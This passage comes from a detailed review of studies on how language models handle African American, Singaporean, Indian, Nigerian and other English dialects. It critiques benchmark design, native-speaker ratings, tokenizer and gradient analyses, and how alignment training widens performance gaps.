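A better test would start with messages that speakers wrote for their own purposes and add an SAE version of each. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) does this for AAE. It takes tweets that an earlier project attributed to AAE speakers, uses Gemini 3 Flash to translate them into SAE, and asks three native speakers to check the translations. Translating in this direction leaves the dialect text unchanged, and models write SAE better than most other varieties.

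The Standard American English version of a question has to keep the local content. Suppose a Singaporean asks about a housing scheme in Singlish. If the model fails on both versions, it lacks information about the scheme, but if it fails only on the Singlish version, the language is the problem. Replacing the scheme with an American one would mix up these two causes.

Researchers could separate the effects of spelling, slang and grammar by correcting only the spelling in one version of each message, replacing only the slang in another and changing only the grammar in a third. They would also need to test combinations, because the effects can overlap, as Pan and colleagues found with the three Singlish rules. Adding an explanation of the local reference to both the original and the SAE version would show how much background knowledge matters.

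Translation can make a text clearer. A translator who writes "there will be trouble" has already resolved any ambiguity, which gives the SAE version an unfair advantage. One remedy is to have speakers translate half of the questions from SAE into their own variety instead, and compare the gap in the two halves.

Several speakers of the variety who have seen the original text should write a single answer key for both versions. Sarcasm and emotion are poor choices for such a test because speakers disagree about them. Li and de Wynter found that this disagreement also limits how well models can match human judgements. When five models graded replies in the dialects, they agreed with native speakers 84% of the time for AAE, where the speakers nearly always agreed with each other, but only 56% of the time for Cornish English, where the speakers often disagreed. Questions with one checkable answer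 avoid most of this problem.

Finally, the test needs far more than 100 questions. Suppose a model gets 9% of questions right only in SAE and 6% right only in Nigerian English, a gap of 3 points. Researchers would need about 1,300 questions, each asked in both varieties, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with McNemar's test at the usual 5% level.

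## How native speakers rate chatbot replies, and whether instructions are followed

Benchmarks with an answer key leave out much of what people use chatbots for. If someone writes about a cousin's wedding, there is no single correct reply, but the writer can tell whether the chatbot understood the message and whether its tone was condescending. Two studies collected native speakers' judgements of this kind. They tested different models under different instructions, and their results look very different.

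### The variety GPT-3.5 wrote back in

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, sent GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. Native speakers had written the messages to other people, mostly about daily life. The researchers prompted the model to reply as the recipient.

The researchers first checked whether GPT-3.5 replied in the sender's variety. They chose ten distinctive features per variety, such as the missing "is" in the Singaporean "Your parcel stuck at customs", and counted them in the messages and the replies. The counts are averages of two annotators:

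| Variety | Features in messages | Features in replies | Replies as share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 295 | 230 | 78% |
| Standard British English | 291 | 210 | 72% |
| Indian English | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| Nigerian English | 44 | 5.5 | 13% |
| Kenyan English | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Irish English | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| AAE | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| Scottish English | 37 | 1 | 3% |
| Singaporean English | 40 | 1 | 3% |
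| Jamaican English | 51 | 1 | 2% |

GPT-3.5 clearly defaulted to standard English, but the gap between 78% and 3% exaggerates how differently it treated the senders. The SAE features include the "-s" in "she eats" and the "is" in "the dog is barking", so a model that wrote SAE to everyone would score well on them. People also don't repeat every feature of a letter when they answer it. For example, a Scottish friend could reply to a message about Hogmanay (New Year's Eve) without using the word. The study has no human replies for comparison.

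The features that survived were mostly words copied from the message, such as "nyama choma", a Kenyan meat dish. Grammatical features rarely survived. The annotators counted 31.5 missing articles in the Kenyan letters and 2.5 in the replies. Distinctively American spelling appeared in 2% of the Nigerian letters and about 45% of the replies to them.

Fleisig and colleagues also found that replies kept more features of varieties from more populous countries, and they suggest the amount of training data may be the reason. That is plausible, but for five of the eight non-standard varieties, the percentage of features kept depends on only one or two features in the replies.

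### What the raters thought of the replies

Replying in SAE isn't necessarily a fault, so the second part of the study asked speakers what they thought. At least 11 native speakers of each variety, recruited online, rated 12 replies each on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much") for most qualities. Six of the 12 were ordinary GPT-3.5 replies. For these, the average ratings in the eight non-standard varieties differed from those in the two standard ones as follows:

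| Quality | Difference from the standard varieties |
|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher |
| Condescension | 15% higher |
| Respect | 10% higher |
| Comprehension of the message | 9% lower |
| Naturalness | 8% lower |

All six differences were statistically significant. Speakers of every non-standard variety found the replies more condescending than SAE and British speakers did, and Jamaican and Singaporean speakers gave the highest ratings. Indian and Jamaican speakers gave the highest ratings for demeaning content. AAE was the only non-standard variety that did not receive more stereotyping than the standard varieties, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found much bias against AAE speakers.

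The percentages probably make the differences sound larger than they were. They appear to compare average ratings on a scale that starts at 1. If, to use invented figures, the average for demeaning content were 1.4 for the standard varieties and 1.75 for the others, the second would be 25% higher, but both would be closer to "not at all" than to "somewhat".

A more serious problem is that the study compares different people's ratings of replies to different messages. The SAE and British messages were Reddit posts from city forums. The Indian, Nigerian, Kenyan, Irish and Jamaican ones were personal letters, the Singaporean ones were text messages, and the AAE ones came from Twitter. A stranger can answer a forum question about where to live, but answering a private letter requires knowing the family, and GPT-3.5 could only write as if it had that knowledge. Raters from different countries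 may also use a five-point scale differently. The stereotyping question asked about stereotypes of "the particular type of English" in the message, and there may be few stereotypes of SAE for its speakers to notice.

In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) object to building such tests from any existing text, because people wrote it for purposes other than talking to a chatbot. The ratings are good evidence that many speakers found fault with GPT-3.5's replies, but much weaker evidence that dialect caused the whole difference.

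### When the prompt asked for the sender's dialect

The other six replies, three from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, were written after the models were instructed to match the sender's "dialect, formality, and tone". This comparison is cleaner because speakers of the same variety rated both kinds of reply.

Across all ten varieties, native speakers rated GPT-3.5's replies 9% higher for stereotyping and 6% lower for comprehension when it imitated the sender's variety than when it did not. GPT-4's imitations scored 10% higher than GPT-3.5's for comprehension and 6% higher for warmth and friendliness, but also 18% higher for stereotyping.

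That last increase was larger for the standard varieties (39%) than for the others (14%). Demeaning content also rose more for the standard varieties (25%) than for the others (1%). GPT-4 therefore treated the two groups more equally, but mainly because its replies to standard speakers got worse. It may have exaggerated any style it was told to match, including SAE.

The raters' comments varied widely. One Nigerian speaker was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me". A Singaporean called the "super exaggerated Singlish" of one reply "slightly cringeworthy", and an AAE speaker was disturbed by the idea of chatbots reproducing AAE.

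No one rated GPT-4's ordinary replies, so the paper's summary, that GPT-4 understands better than GPT-3.5 but stereotypes more, applies only to replies in which both models imitated the sender. Both models are long out of date. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of stereotyping, but it measures the traits that models attribute to people who write in AAE, not the quality of replies to them.

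### Newer models told which variety to use

The 2026 study by Li and de Wynter tested newer models on more practical requests. Its 1,000 prompts per variety came from five existing collections, covering general conversation, school maths, coding, cooking and a mix of other tasks. Three native speakers graded each reply on six criteria:

- it is in the requested variety
- it makes sense, suits the culture and contains an explanation where needed
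- it is correct
- its grammar and spelling are good
- it is not cut off
- it follows the prompt exactly and completely

A reply passed only if a majority of the graders accepted it on every criterion. These are the pass rates:

| Variety | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire English | 97.6% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| AAE | 96.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 79.8% |
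| Geordie (Tyneside, north-east England) | 71.0% | 64.4% | 53.3% | 56.0% |
| Cornish English | 58.3% | 55.1% | 29.3% | 18.7% |

The AAE results look far better than anything in the ChatGPT study, but the conditions were much easier. Li and de Wynter named the variety in the prompt, told the model to speak nothing else and included the grading criteria. Ordinary users do none of this, and the researchers say that their prompt is unlike normal use.

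The criteria also don't cover stereotyping or condescension, the worst complaints about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A reply in exaggerated AAE could pass if the graders accepted it as AAE, so a 96% pass rate doesn't mean that speakers would like the replies.

The pass rates also do not measure a dialect gap, because the study has no SAE replies for comparison and a perfect answer in SAE would fail for being in the wrong variety. The test is strict because a reply must meet all six criteria to pass. A model that met each criterion 91% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 57% of the time, which is close to Claude's rate for Cornish English.

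The graders' most common comment on the Cornish set, made 212 times, was that the reply was in the wrong language, often the Celtic language Cornish instead of the English dialect. But the four models produced roughly 2,400 failing replies, so confusion over the name explains at most about 9% of them, unless many graders saw the problem and didn't mention it. Coding doesn't explain the low scores either. It was the hardest task, with an average pass rate of 25.6% in Cornish English, but leaving it out would raise the overall Cornish average only from about 40% to 45%.

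Part of the difference in ratings between dialects may come from the graders, since each variety had its own group of three. A strict group for Cornish and a lenient one for Yorkshire would create a difference even if the replies were equally good. Still, all four models did worse in Geordie than in Yorkshire English, which suggests that success in one dialect does not reliably predict success in a closely related one.

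### Whether models follow instructions less well

A chatbot can understand a dialect and still ignore part of a request, for example by writing four paragraphs when the user asked for three. Lee and colleagues state that models are worse at following instructions in non-standard English, but they cite only one earlier study for this, which they also cite for stereotyping and condescension. It seems to be the study by Fleisig and colleagues, in which the messages were letters, posts and texts, and raters judged comprehension and tone, not whether the model followed instructions.

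The usual test of this ability is IFEval, a benchmark with 541 English prompts. Each contains one to three instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword or writing a set number of paragraphs. Researchers have extended it to several other languages:

- *M-IFEval* (2025) covers Spanish, French and Japanese.
- *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) uses a machine translation into Finnish.
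- *Benchmarking Hindi LLMs* (2025) keeps 22 of the 25 instruction types but has new prompts on Indian themes.

There seems to be no published instruction-following test for varieties of English, so the claim that models follow instructions less well in them rests on indirect evidence. One would be fairly easy to make, since speakers could reword the prompts of an existing test while keeping the keywords and numbers. They would have to check that the instructions stayed clear, because a model's response to an ambiguous prompt can look like a failure to follow instructions, as with the misread function name in ReDial.

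Li and de Wynter's study reports no separate pass rate for following the prompt, but a reply had to meet this criterion to pass overall. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini therefore followed the prompt in at least 95% of their AAE replies. Since they could not exceed 100% in SAE, the gap between the two varieties was at most about 5 points under the study's favourable conditions. In Yorkshire English the gap was at most about 3 points, even though poor compliance with the prompt was the main fault among the few replies that failed. For Cornish English, this reasoning gives no useful limit because so many replies failed for unknown reasons.

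Harvey and colleagues tested Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, with prompts in several dialects, which they generated using the grammatical features in Multi-VALUE. They found that Rufus gave lower-quality replies to these prompts, and that typos made the problem worse. The study measured the quality of answers to shoppers' questions, which overlaps with instruction following but isn't the same thing.

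The closest direct test measures whether a chatbot completes a task. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria use a customer-service agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Each participant received four tasks, such as returning a delivered order, and typed the requests in their own words. A task counted as successful only if the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gave the user all the required information.

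| US participants | SAE speakers | AAE speakers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| Aged 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| Aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

The overall difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The increase with age is less certain, because the oldest AAE group had only 22 people, about half as many as the others.

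Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent's success rate was 46.2% for Indians, 43.7% for Nigerians and 43.5% for Kenyans, compared with 49.2% for SAE speakers. None of these differences was significant, but the test could easily have missed a real one. With about 40 people per group and four tasks each, only a gap of around 11 points or more would be significant, even if each person's four results were independent.

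Dialect may not be the reason for the AAE gap. The study recruited white participants who said they spoke SAE and Black participants who said they spoke AAE, so the groups differed in more than language. Some AAE speakers may also have typed in SAE, since people often write differently to a shop than to friends. A task could also fail because the participant forgot to pass on one of the requests. Running the agent again on SAE translations of the AAE speakers' messages would show how much of the 11-point gap comes from wording.

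## Tracing the gap through tokenizer, pre-training and internal representations

Most of the studies so far compare a model's answers in two varieties, which measures the gap but reveals little about its source. Yang looked for the source inside the models, examining the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces for the model), the training signal that a text produces, and the model's internal state as it answers. The work also includes an experiment with reward models.

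### ReDial on newer models

Yang first reran a modified version of ReDial on eight models, most of them newer than those in the original study:

| Model | SAE, step by step | AAE, step by step | Gap (points) | Gap without reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
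| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 5.2 |

(The paper's results call the larger Qwen model 27B, but its list of models has only a 32B version.)

Every model did worse on AAE prompts, with or without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, the average gap was 3.5 points and was fairly even across tasks, from about 3 points in planning to 4.2 in maths. These results are better evidence of a general difficulty with AAE prompts than those of the original study, where GPT-4o's gap came mostly from planning.

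The gaps measured without reasoning probably understate the real ones. Yang made the planning problems harder by requiring answers in seconds, and without reasoning six of the eight models solved fewer than 3% of them in either variety. Scores that low leave little room for a gap between varieties on a task that makes up a quarter of the overall score.

GPT-5.5's gap is about the same as o1's 2.6 points in 2024, but the two tests are too different to show whether newer models have improved. Yang removed duplicates, restored wording from the original benchmarks and had GPT-5 Mini correct the grammar of some maths problems. The original benchmarks exist only in SAE, so some of this cleaning may have improved only the SAE versions. If the AAE versions kept mistakes like the "15 more boxes" of apple pie, part of the gap still comes from faulty questions.

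### Tokens and dialect spelling

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually of between 30,000 and 200,000 entries. In the most common method, byte-pair encoding, developers build the vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Common words end up as one token and rare spellings as several. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) gives an example in which "doing" might be a single token, while "doin" might become "do" and "in". The model then has to learn that these two tokens together mean the same as "doing".

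Yang compared seven tokenizers, including those of BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-5. Tweets by AAE speakers averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than versions of the same tweets that people had rewritten in SAE. In text generated by Multi-VALUE's rules, AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English took more tokens than SAE, while Indian English and Singlish took fewer, probably because the rules for those two drop many small words.

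That order is a problem for any simple theory that extra tokens cause the performance gap. Chicano English has more tokens than SAE but the smallest losses in most of the rule-based tests, and Singlish has the fewest tokens and the largest losses. Yang also points out that speakers of the varieties with more tokens have lower incomes in the United States, but with five varieties this could easily be a coincidence.

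### Forcing the model to read characters

A tokenizer could still hurt performance by splitting dialect words badly. To test this, Yang tokenized ReDial one character at a time for nine instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. "Doing" becomes five tokens and "doin" four, so neither spelling benefits from being a single familiar token. If the usual splits cause the gap at inference, splitting by character should shrink it.

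The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, and the average change was not statistically significant. The models' uncertainty about the next token also stayed higher for AAE than for SAE in 93% of the pairs, whichever way the text was split.

The test therefore makes it unlikely that bad splits when a model answers cause most of the gap, but it could easily miss a smaller contribution. If a fifth of a model's answers change between right and wrong from one variety to the other, the standard error of its gap on 1,200 questions is about 1.3 points, and the standard error of the change in its gap can be as high as 1.8 points. Averaging over nine models reduces the 1.8 points to about 0.6 at best, so an effect of 1 point, nearly a third of the typical gap, might not be statistically significant.

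Character tokens are also unusual input for these models. Yang took the method from *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 90.8% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 79.4% and OLMo-2-7B 62.0%. When asked which of two words was misspelt, a real misspelling or a correct word split into characters, Llama-3.1-8B did little better than guessing. Yang's test thus compares two texts that both look misspelt to the model, which may hide a difference that exists with normal tokenization.

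More importantly, the models had already learned from text split in the usual way. If a model saw "doin" as "do" and "in" throughout training and never properly learned what the combination means, spelling it out later won't supply the missing knowledge. The test therefore covers only the tokenizer's effect when a model answers, not while it learns.

To measure that effect, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers. Wegmann and colleagues did this with small, 110-million-parameter BERT models, varying the size of the vocabulary, the text used to build it and the rules for dividing text into word-like units before any merging. They tested the models on language-understanding tasks in SAE, with typos added, and after Multi-VALUE had rewritten them into five varieties. The dividing rules affected performance most. The best tokenizer for these tasks was not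 the best for tasks such as identifying an author, which depend on exact spelling.

*TokSuite* (2025) likewise found that the choice of tokenizer significantly affects how well a model copes with altered text. Results were similar at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The most robust tokenizer had one of the smallest vocabularies, 32,000 tokens built from English text alone, although it did worse on unaltered text. In English, however, the tokenizers scored about the same on several kinds of alteration. Neither study shows how much of a large model's dialect gap comes from its tokenizer, but both are reasons not to dismiss the tokenizer based on the character test.

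### What the gradients measure

Yang next looked for a cause in pre-training. During training, a model predicts each token of a text, and the training algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct token more probable. The gradient gives the direction and relative size of these adjustments. Two texts with similar gradients change the weights in similar ways, so the model learns roughly the same thing from each.

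The usual measure is cosine similarity. For gradients a and b,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Yang calculated gradients for ReDial texts in nine base models, without changing any weights, and compared each SAE text with several altered versions of itself. The baseline is the similarity between SAE texts for different problems.

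| Pair of texts | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| SAE texts of two unrelated problems | 0.57 |
| SAE and the same text with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| SAE and the same text with extra characters inserted (5%) | 0.47 |
| SAE and the same text with 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| SAE and AAE versions of the same problem | 0.35 |
| SAE and the same text with random capitals | 0.34 |
| SAE and the same text with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

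The SAE version of a problem thus pushes the model in a direction more like that of an unrelated SAE problem than that of its own AAE version. Yang concludes that dialect is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text.

Alternating capitals are a good reason to doubt this. They keep every word and its meaning, yet they change the gradient more than AAE does. Text in alternating capitals also had slightly lower perplexity per token than ordinary SAE (a median ratio of 0.92), perhaps partly because capitals break words into more and shorter tokens. So a text can have a very different gradient without being harder for the model to predict.

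A simpler explanation is that gradients mostly follow surface form. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026), the source of the gradient method, describes a text's gradient as the sum of three parts: one common to all texts, one from its meaning and one from its surface form. Two unrelated ReDial problems in SAE share the common part and much of their surface form, including standard spelling and, if they come from the same task, similar layout and stock phrases. The two versions of one problem share their meaning but differ in surface form. If surface form contributes more than meaning, the unrelated pair will score higher, even if the model learns equally well from both varieties.

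Kazdan and colleagues observed this pattern without any dialect text. In smaller or weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation or recapitalised copy were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English texts, and sometimes less similar. In more capable models, the gradients of texts with the same meaning became more similar than those of unrelated texts. Yang's base models have at most 12 billion parameters, so the AAE result may partly reflect their size.

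A better comparison would pair each SAE text with the AAE version of the same problem and with the AAE version of a different problem. Both pairs would differ in variety, so any extra similarity in the same-problem pair would have to come from the shared problem.

The gradients also don't help explain wrong answers. Their average similarity was 0.348 for problems that a model solved in both varieties and 0.354 for the rest. Yang takes this as evidence that training on dialect is distorted whether or not a problem is difficult. But if the mismatch in gradients caused the accuracy gap, one would expect a larger mismatch on the problems that models get wrong.

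### Better evidence for a cause in pre-training

The prediction errors are more informative than the gradients. All nine base models predicted the AAE texts less well, with an average loss 0.56 higher per token, or a perplexity about 75% higher. These models had not had alignment training, so at least this difference arose before SFT and preference tuning.

Some of the gap may be unavoidable. African American English (AAE) has no single standard spelling, so even a perfect predictor would often have to split its probability between "fo'" and "for". To find out whether AAE is harder to learn, researchers would have to train a model on equal amounts of AAE and standard English and compare how quickly its predictions improve in each.

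Open collections of training text contain little African American English (AAE). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for AAE in 12 of these collections. In most of them, it made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, the share was 0.0009%. The true shares may be lower. When AAE speakers checked samples from C4, a widely used collection of web pages, they found AAE features in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers.

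Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters that developers use to remove low-quality or toxic text, and most were more likely to keep SAE than AAE. Training data already contains little AAE, and filtering removes a disproportionate share of it. This scarcity is a plausible cause of the higher prediction errors, but the researchers did not train models on different amounts of AAE to see whether the gap changed.

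### Internal states, noise and translation

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a new set of numbers called a hidden state. Yang trained a simple classifier to identify whether a ReDial problem was in SAE or AAE from the hidden state at the point of answering. It was right at least 99% of the time with normal tokens and at least 86% of the time with character tokens.

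The classifier's result shows that the models still carry information about the variety when they answer. A model needs this information to reply in the user's variety, for example, so its presence isn't a fault in itself. It would be a problem only if it also made answers worse, which this experiment did not test.

Yang then compared the hidden states of SAE texts with those of dialect, noisy and translated versions. In the last layer, the dialect versions were closer to SAE than nearly all the others. Yet AAE lowered accuracy on ReDial by 3.09 points, while the noise and translations lowered it by only 0.04 to 1.23 points. (GPT-5.5's gap with reasoning is also 3.09 points, which may be a coincidence, since this experiment used the nine smaller models.)

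Taken at face value, this means that AAE hurts performance more than an equally large disturbance to the text. That would fit the original ReDial study, where two models did worse on AAE than on misspelt SAE of the same perplexity. It would also mean that overall similarity between hidden states poorly predicts whether a model will answer correctly.

But the losses from noise are suspiciously small. As Yang describes it, the program that drops 15% of characters drops digits as readily as any other character. A maths problem containing five digits would lose at least one of them 56% of the time, which would usually change the answer. The translations include Khmer and Yoruba, which models of this size usually handle far worse than English. If such changes lower scores by barely a point, the program may have left the numbers intact, or the models may have been inferring many answers from the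 multiple-choice options without fully understanding the problem.

Some of the loss in AAE may also come from faulty rewrites. Yang used a model that scores the similarity of two texts to check that dialect texts keep their meaning. The paired AAE and SAE tweets scored 0.92 and Multi-VALUE's sentences scored above 0.98, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But this check did not cover ReDial, and one stray "more" in a long maths problem would hardly change such a score.

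Yang concludes that the gap enters and accumulates at every stage of building a model. The experiments showed differences between SAE and AAE at each stage examined, but a difference at one stage may carry over from an earlier one. As Yang acknowledges, no models were trained for the study, so the results cannot show where the gap arises.

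## Dialogues from the United States, India and Nigeria before and after alignment training

Ryan and colleagues used their transcripts of American, Indian and Nigerian word-guessing games to test models before and after alignment training. The base models did almost equally badly on all three groups' games, with a gap of about 1 point between groups. After alignment training, the largest gap was 17.1 points.

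### The guessing game

For *MD3*, Eisenstein, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) recorded pairs of people playing a guessing game over video calls. One player described a secret word or name without saying it or any of five related words, and the other guessed. Players in all three countries drew their secret words and names at random from the same pool.

The Indian players were native Telugu speakers and the Nigerian players were native Yoruba speakers, so each group covers only a small part of its country's English. The Americans came from the western states and included some AAE speakers, so the baseline is spoken American English rather than the edited SAE of most benchmarks.

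Ryan and colleagues kept only the games that the players reported winning, and cut each transcript just before the correct guess. In one American game, the describer mentions a company owner comparable to Bill Gates, popular phones and a bitten fruit, and the model has to name Steve Jobs. An answer counts as correct if it contains the secret word and none of the forbidden ones.

### Accuracy at each stage

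The researchers tested nine models, each with 7 billion parameters, from two families:

| Base model | After SFT | After preference tuning | Method of preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mistral SFT | Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO |
| Mistral 7B | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling LM 7B | Reinforcement learning |
| Llama 2 7B | Tülu 2 | Tülu 2 DPO | DPO |
| Llama 2 7B | (never released) | Llama 2 Chat | Reinforcement learning |

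The base models named the secret word in about 5% of games for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral, whichever country the players came from. SFT then raised Mistral's accuracy by these amounts, in points:

| SFT version | American | Nigerian | Indian | Growth of the Nigerian gap | Growth of the Indian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 | 8.4 | 16.0 |

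The last two columns show the change in each group's gap with Americans, calculated as the American gain minus that group's gain. All three groups gained, but Indians gained only a little over half as much as Americans. The paper doesn't specify which model had the 17.1-point gap. OpenChat would fit, since its Indian gap started at about 1 point and grew by 16.0. Zephyr would also fit if preference tuning added about 2 points to Mistral SFT's gap.

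Preference tuning had much less effect. Accuracy on the American games rose significantly from Mistral SFT to Zephyr. No group's accuracy changed significantly from OpenChat to Starling, although the Nigerian score fell the most. Ryan and colleagues take this as a sign that preference tuning also widens the gap, but the evidence is weak. One group's change can be significant and another's not, even when the two changes don't differ significantly from each other. This is especially likely if there are more American games, because a change in them would be easier to detect. The small effect also doesn't rule out bias in reward models, which other researchers have tested directly.

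SFT also didn't widen the gap between American and Indian scores in every model. The chat version of Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, went through SFT but not preference tuning. It gained 7.4 points on the Indian games, 4.0 on the American and 2.4 on the Nigerian. Changes this small could be chance, but they don't fit a rule that SFT always raises American scores most.

### Whether the relative gap grew

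With base scores this low, the absolute gap was almost bound to widen once SFT made the models competent. But the relative gap grew too. A gap of 1 point on a score of about 8% is a relative gap of about 12%. Adding the SFT gains to a starting score of 8% gives roughly these results:

| Model | American | Nigerian | Indian | Relative gap, Nigerian | Relative gap, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
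| Mistral SFT | 37% | 28% | 23% | 24% | 38% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 44% | 36% | 28% | 19% | 36% |

The gap in wrong answers also grew. Mistral SFT made about 22% more wrong guesses on the Indian games than on the American ones, while the base model made about 1% more. If SFT had multiplied every group's accuracy by the same factor, a 1-point gap would have grown to about 5 points, but it grew to 15.

### What a score near zero can hide

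That calculation treats the base model's 1-point gap as exact, but the gap is very uncertain at such low scores. *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding* (Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi, 2024) used 414 American and 212 Indian games from the same dataset. With samples of about that size, the gap between two scores of 8% has a margin of error of plus or minus 4.5 points. The gap's growth of 14 points after SFT is well beyond chance, but the base model could have had a relative gap of 40% or none at all.

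The base models may also have failed for reasons unrelated to dialect. The prompt described the game and ended with "Secret Word:", but gave no solved example, and a base model can continue such a text without giving an answer. Suppose Mistral already understood the games as well as Mistral SFT but gave a usable answer only about a fifth of the time. It would then score about 8% on the American games and 5% on the Indian ones. The test could not reliably distinguish that 3-point gap from the 1-point gap observed. In that case, SFT would have exposed an existing gap by teaching the model to answer, rather than creating one.

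The form of a model's answer affects its score on this test. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at first scored lower than its own base model because it began with an explanation and ran out of its 10-token limit. When Ryan and colleagues allowed 100 tokens and used the model's normal chat format, it beat the base model and did best on the American games.

Showing the base models a few solved games first would be a fairer comparison. The researchers did include one worked example in the study's nine-language question-answering test. They could also have compared the probability each model gave the secret word with the probabilities it gave other candidates, which doesn't require the model to answer in a particular form.

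### Harder games or harder English

The games also differ in more than dialect. Comparing scores before and after SFT would normally cancel out a fixed difference in difficulty, because harder games would lower the score at both stages. But this works only if the base model plays well enough for difficulty to affect its score. If it fails at nearly everything, harder games lower the score only after SFT, and the resulting gap looks as if SFT created it.

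The secret words may be one source of difficulty. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the words probably still over-represent Western people and things. Nigerian players skipped 23.7% of them, compared with 12.9% for Indians and 12.0% for Americans. Keeping only the games that players won removes most of the words they didn't know, but the clues can still depend on local knowledge. One Nigerian describer began the clues for "science fiction" with the commercial, science and art classes in secondary school. Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) gives the example of chicken, which Nigerians described as "what we use to eat our jollof rice", while Americans said it "can be made into strips".

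Unfamiliar secret words don't explain the whole pattern. The Nigerian players had the most trouble with them, but the Mistral models gained least on the Indian games.

The Indian players may have given clues that are harder to follow in a transcript. Their games averaged 57 words and 6.8 turns, compared with 42 words and 4.1 turns for the Americans. One describer got a partner to say "speed" by asking about a motorbike's accelerator, then "light" by asking what people turn on in the dark, and then asked for the word in the middle. The answer is evidently "speed of light", but no single clue describes it.

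In samples of 30 games that GPT-4 got wrong, Srirag and colleagues found such piece-by-piece descriptions in 16 Indian games and 3 American ones. The counts for Llama 3 70B were only 2 and 0, so these descriptions may be an important cause of errors for GPT-4 but not for models in general.

### Adding and removing the dialect

Srirag and colleagues also tried to separate the English from the content. They used Multi-VALUE to put Indian English grammar into the American games, and had GPT-4 Turbo remove the dialect from the Indian ones. They then tested three chat models on naming the secret word:

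| Games | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 67.8% | 52.7% | 60.5% |
| American with Indian grammar added | 60.0% | 40.0% | 54.0% |
| Indian with dialect removed | 45.8% | 39.7% | 45.8% |
| Indian | 45.6% | 34.4% | 43.8% |

The average gap in scores between the original American and Indian games is 19.1 points. Adding Indian grammar to the American games lowered scores by an average of 9.0 points, while removing the dialect from the Indian games raised them by only 2.5.

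Both kinds of rewriting probably also destroyed some clues. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes summarised a conversation instead of rewriting it, and its versions averaged 43 words, compared with 57 for the originals. Multi-VALUE's versions were also shorter than the originals. Lost clues would make removing the dialect look less helpful than it is, and make adding it look more harmful. The researchers also dropped failed rewrites, so the rows don't cover exactly the same games. Still, if the true effect of the dialect is between 2.5 and 9 points, more than half of the gap comes from something else.

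A second task supports this. When the models could choose from a list of all the secret words in the dataset, the gap fell to 6.3 points for GPT-4 and 10.6 for Llama 3 70B. It was 3.3 points for GPT-3.5, not the 21.0 printed in the paper, but the list seems to have interfered with that model's guessing, since it did slightly worse on the American games with the list than without it. A list helps most when a clue has several reasonable answers. One Indian describer's clue for "engine" was something found in the front part of a car, which could also be a headlight or a bonnet. The models may have understood many of the Indian clues but guessed another word that fitted.

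These results come from finished assistants, so they can't show which stage of training produced the gap. The gap isn't limited to the 7-billion-parameter models of 2023, since GPT-4 had a gap of 22.2 points when it had to name the word without a list to choose from.

### Fine-tuning on the games themselves

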